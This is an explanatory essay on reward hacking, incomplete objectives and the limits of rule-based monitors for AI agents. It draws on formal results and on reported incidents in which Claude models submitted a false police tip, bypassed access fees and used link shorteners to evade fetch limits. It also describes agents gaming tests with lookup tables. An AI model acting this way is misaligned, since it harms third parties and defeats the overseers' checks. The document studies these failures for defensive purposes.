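A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable over the robot's eight possible choices of rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2).

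Even the first proxy stops being safe if the robot can choose at random whether to clean. Cleaning the attic half the time scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

The same thing happens in general. Over the set of all policies that can randomise, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest for policies that may toss a coin at the start and stick to the result:

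1. Suppose the rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ rises, both expected rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. For any other policy π, one mixture has the same proxy reward as π, at λ = α, and one has the same true reward, at λ = β.
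4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
5. So α = β for every policy, and both rewards give the same ranking.

A harder proof covers policies that choose afresh at each step. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that score close to the maximum, or to those that are nearly deterministic.

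For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every reward forms an unhackable pair with another reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find one, change the true reward gradually until two policies it ranked differently first become tied. No ranking has been reversed at that point. This construction fails if policies can randomize, because other policies then fill the space between the tied two, and some of those are already in the wrong order.

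A guarantee over a finite set of policies can be narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is unhackable over a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the corrected proxy. This guarantee is useful if training reaches that best policy, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through before then.

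### What the theorem implies for monitors

A monitor's verdict becomes a proxy reward if a run scores 1 for passing and 0 for an alarm. A policy's expected proxy reward is then its pass rate. Suppose the true reward is 1 for an intended run and 0 for any other, and the shop is comparing three finished agents. The figures are invented:

| Agent | Runs that keep the tests-folder rule | Runs that do what the developer wants |
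|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 80% |
| B | 97% | 85% |
| C | 100% | 40% |

The pass rate is a safe guide for comparing A and B. Adding C makes it hackable, because C never touches the tests folder and often writes lookups. The theorem about finite sets guarantees that some safe proxy exists for these three agents, but not that the shop's rule is one. Checking the rule would require the last column, which the shop wanted the monitor to replace.

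The theorem is about how rewards rank policies, so it doesn't make the alarms less accurate. When the file monitor flags an edit, the agent has edited the folder. A pair can be hackable without an agent ever finding the hack. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident.

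"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation. A shield limits the policies. But if it only blocks edits to the tests folder, the agent can still choose, with any probabilities, between repairing the code and writing a lookup table of the expected test outputs. The paper's theorem still applies to this smaller set of policies, so the test score remains hackable.

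### When the proxy leaves something out

Skalse and colleagues show that a bad outcome is possible, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it is certain. In the paper's model, a person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). More of any feature is better, but the features compete for limited resources.

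One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no feature can fall below zero:

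| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, which could persuade the designers that the objective is good, but then falls below its starting value.

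The first theorem in the paper is that if the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce that feature a little more and spend the freed resources on something in the proxy. The second theorem is that the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, a condition typically met because of diminishing returns.

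These are strong assumptions. The robot has to optimise one fixed objective to the end, and a system that stopped at the second row of the table would have done only good. The omitted features also have to compete with the rewarded ones, because leaving out something that the agent has no reason to sacrifice does no harm.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a large reward for the final goal and a small one for an intermediate step. In its main example, reaching the goal commits the agent to a long period without reward, so the agent earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever.

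### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody writes such contracts in practice. The paper's example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though the agreement looks complete.

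Several of the reasons they give for such gaps apply directly to the shop's rules:

| Why contracts have gaps | The same gap in the shop's rules |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | The developer never imagined a lookup of expected answers |
| Drafting a term takes too much effort | Listing every legitimate reason to edit a test would take days |
| No court could verify the term | No event in the log corresponds to "the code is easy to maintain" |
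| The parties plan to renegotiate | The developer expects to revise the rules after the first month |
| A third party will settle disputes | A manager will decide unclear cases |

For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, and think designers should plan for them.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, a court would not make a buyer pay for rotten peas, even if the contract did not mention quality. A monitor compiled from a formula checks only what the formula states. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can supply implied terms as people do. Asking an LLM judge whether the developer would have accepted a run is a modest version of this, but it is subject to the judge's errors, such as treating a user's thanks as proof of good work.

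### Conditions that involve more than one run

Some conditions are easy to write down but impossible to check on one trace. Suppose the shop also uses an agent to decide on refunds for late parcels, and it must treat similar customers alike. One customer gets a refund and another, whose parcel was just as late, doesn't. Either decision could be acceptable by itself. The violation is a relation between the two runs:

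∀t ∀t′ (same_case(t, t′) → same_decision(t, t′)),

where t and t′ stand for any two runs. Researchers call a condition of this kind a hyperproperty. Two finished runs can refute this one, so a monitor that stores past decisions can catch violations of it. But somebody has to define "same case", and that definition contains most of the difficulty. If it requires the same parcel value, the same delay and the same wording, hardly any two cases will match.

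A fairness condition can also concern rates. Suppose the agent grants 70% of 200 requests from one district and 60% of 200 from another. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points, so the shop has some evidence of unequal treatment but little idea of its size. No single refusal violates the condition, so a monitor has no particular action to block.

Conditions about what would have happened otherwise are even harder to monitor. To find out whether a customer's name affected a refusal, the shop could rerun the agent with only the name changed. If the agent refuses 40% of such requests at random, a single different answer could be due to chance, so the shop needs many repetitions under each name. It also needs a copy of the environment, since it can't ask a real customer to have the conversation again.

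Barke and Murali give the same form to the security condition that an agent's output must not depend on the content of an untrusted source. Developers can replace this condition with a rule that can be checked on a single trace, such as "never pass data from an untrusted source to a tool without validating it". Like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, this rule also blocks some harmless uses of the data.

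Even a single run can have more than one valid trace. In another of their examples, the rule forbids an agent from acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires a file and hands the work to a sub-agent. The log could reasonably record the parent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. The run satisfies the rule in the first case, but in the second the sub-agent's own acquisition breaks it.

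### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Recent incidents show how hard it is to choose the right rule in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

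The best-documented case took place on July 18, 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about homicides. The model filled in and submitted the page's form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

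The title of Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the instruction that was already in place. A form submission deletes nothing, so a monitor for that instruction could easily have labelled the tip harmless. Other rules might have done better:

| Rule | Would it have caught the tip? | Intended runs it would stop or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Submit nothing destructive | Only if the labeller counts false testimony as destructive | Few |
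| Submit nothing to an address ending in .gov | No, because the site's address ends in .com | Harmless searches on government sites |
| Claim nothing as fact without support in the record | Probably, if the labeller recognises invented testimony | Form tests that use made-up names and orders |
| Get a person's approval before submitting any form | Yes | Searches, sign-ups and probably much of the assigned task |
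| Work only on copies of websites | Yes | Any test that needs the live web |

One could now write a rule against false police tips that would stop almost no intended runs, but nobody had a reason to write it before July. The approval rule is more realistic because its author would only have needed to know that a submitted form is hard to take back. It might also have prevented the separate case that Fortune describes, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

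The approval rule does not cover the other three kinds of action. Link shorteners need a different check, because a monitor that only compares the requested address with a list of permitted ones checks the shortener's address and not the destination. The monitor would have to follow the link and check where it leads.

Anthropic's response was close to the last row of the table. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But Anthropic expects ambiguous tasks every day in real use, so it relies on several layers of defence, including alignment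 training and classifiers.

### Partial rules against serious harm

Still, a rule can prevent a disaster without describing good work. For example, "No deletion without approval" protects the shop's customer records even if the agent's code is poor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no monitor, but their example can be extended with one that keeps a feature above a minimum. Starting from the same state as before and optimising the same proxy, the system ends as follows:

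| Minimum diversity | Minimum well-being | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| 7 | 7 | 16.0 |

A limit on diversity alone helps, although well-being still falls to zero. Limits on both diversity and well-being bring utility close to its maximum of 20, without anyone having to specify the ideal balance. Limits set at the starting values prevent all harm but also all improvement, so utility stays at 16. This last case resembles one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which the robot must leave every unmentioned feature unchanged. They consider this difficult in practice because the designers would have to protect features they haven't listed.

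False alarms do the least harm when the forbidden action is rarely part of intended work. The shop loses little by forbidding its coding agent to delete the whole customer table, but a rule against transfers would do a bank far more harm, as the AgentDojo banking runs showed.

Partial rules can also catch some failures that nobody foresaw, if they concern results instead of methods. A monitor that reads the database and raises an alarm when more than 100 records disappear in a day will detect the loss whether it comes from a cleanup script, a faulty import or a method nobody has thought of. But it will raise no alarm if the agent keeps every record and changes all the delivery addresses.

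### Learning rules from failures

A developer can also add rules as they find failures. Barke and Murali suggest using recorded traces to improve specifications, and VIGIL found gaps in published skills by examining agents' runs. After discovering the lookup, the shop might consider adding the rule "no date from the tests may appear in the function's code".

Somebody should review such a rule before it takes effect, because it can flag correct code. For example, the shop may have changed couriers on a particular date, in which case the function needs a special case for that date and a good test will check it. Testing the rule on past runs that people have accepted would reveal some of these false alarms, but even if it flags none of 300 accepted runs, its false-positive rate could still be about 1%.

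Rules learned from one failure may not cover the next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible response to agents that break out of a test, but it probably would not have stopped the police tip, because that agent was supposed to use live websites and had not escaped from a test environment.

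The Good–Turing estimate uses the record of past failures to give a rough chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of recorded failures. If a team has recorded 40 failures and 10 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance is about one in four. The estimate assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones, which may not be true after a change of model or task. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

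The violations that monitors miss can be numerous, or at least hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Across 9.2 million transcripts, even a reviewer that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 10,000 would produce about 920 false alarms. Novaknown reports that a model sent a tip to the police and that Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, more than ten weeks later.

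Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some theoretical support for revising the objective repeatedly. In their model, a person can guarantee improvement by updating the objective at regular intervals so that it always contains the features that matter most at the time. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start, when both are scarce. Once all four features reach 5, the person should stop the system. The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks it, and never wastes resources. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person must also be able to observe the level of every feature, including community well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure.

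### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The remaining option is to leave gaps in the objective and let a person fill them as cases arise, as a court does with a contract. For example, the developer doesn't need to define what counts as a legitimate test repair if a manager can judge each proposed edit.

How well this works depends on which cases reach the manager. A monitor can send the cases where its confidence is low, but failures that nobody foresaw often aren't among them. The file monitor, for example, reports with complete confidence that the lookup breaks no rule. When the Verifier Foundation Model missed violations on real insurance calls, it usually marked them as satisfied with high confidence. Choosing cases by their stakes avoids this weakness, because a submission to an outside party can go to a person even when the monitor flags nothing.

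If an agent submits 1,000 forms a day and a person takes a minute to check each one, reviewing them all takes almost 17 hours. Exempting search boxes and other forms that leave no record might reduce the number to 50, which would take less than an hour. But each exemption is another written rule, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless forms may also stop reading them carefully.

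A few seconds of attention would probably have been enough for the police tip, since anyone reading the form would have known that a language model had not been near the scene.
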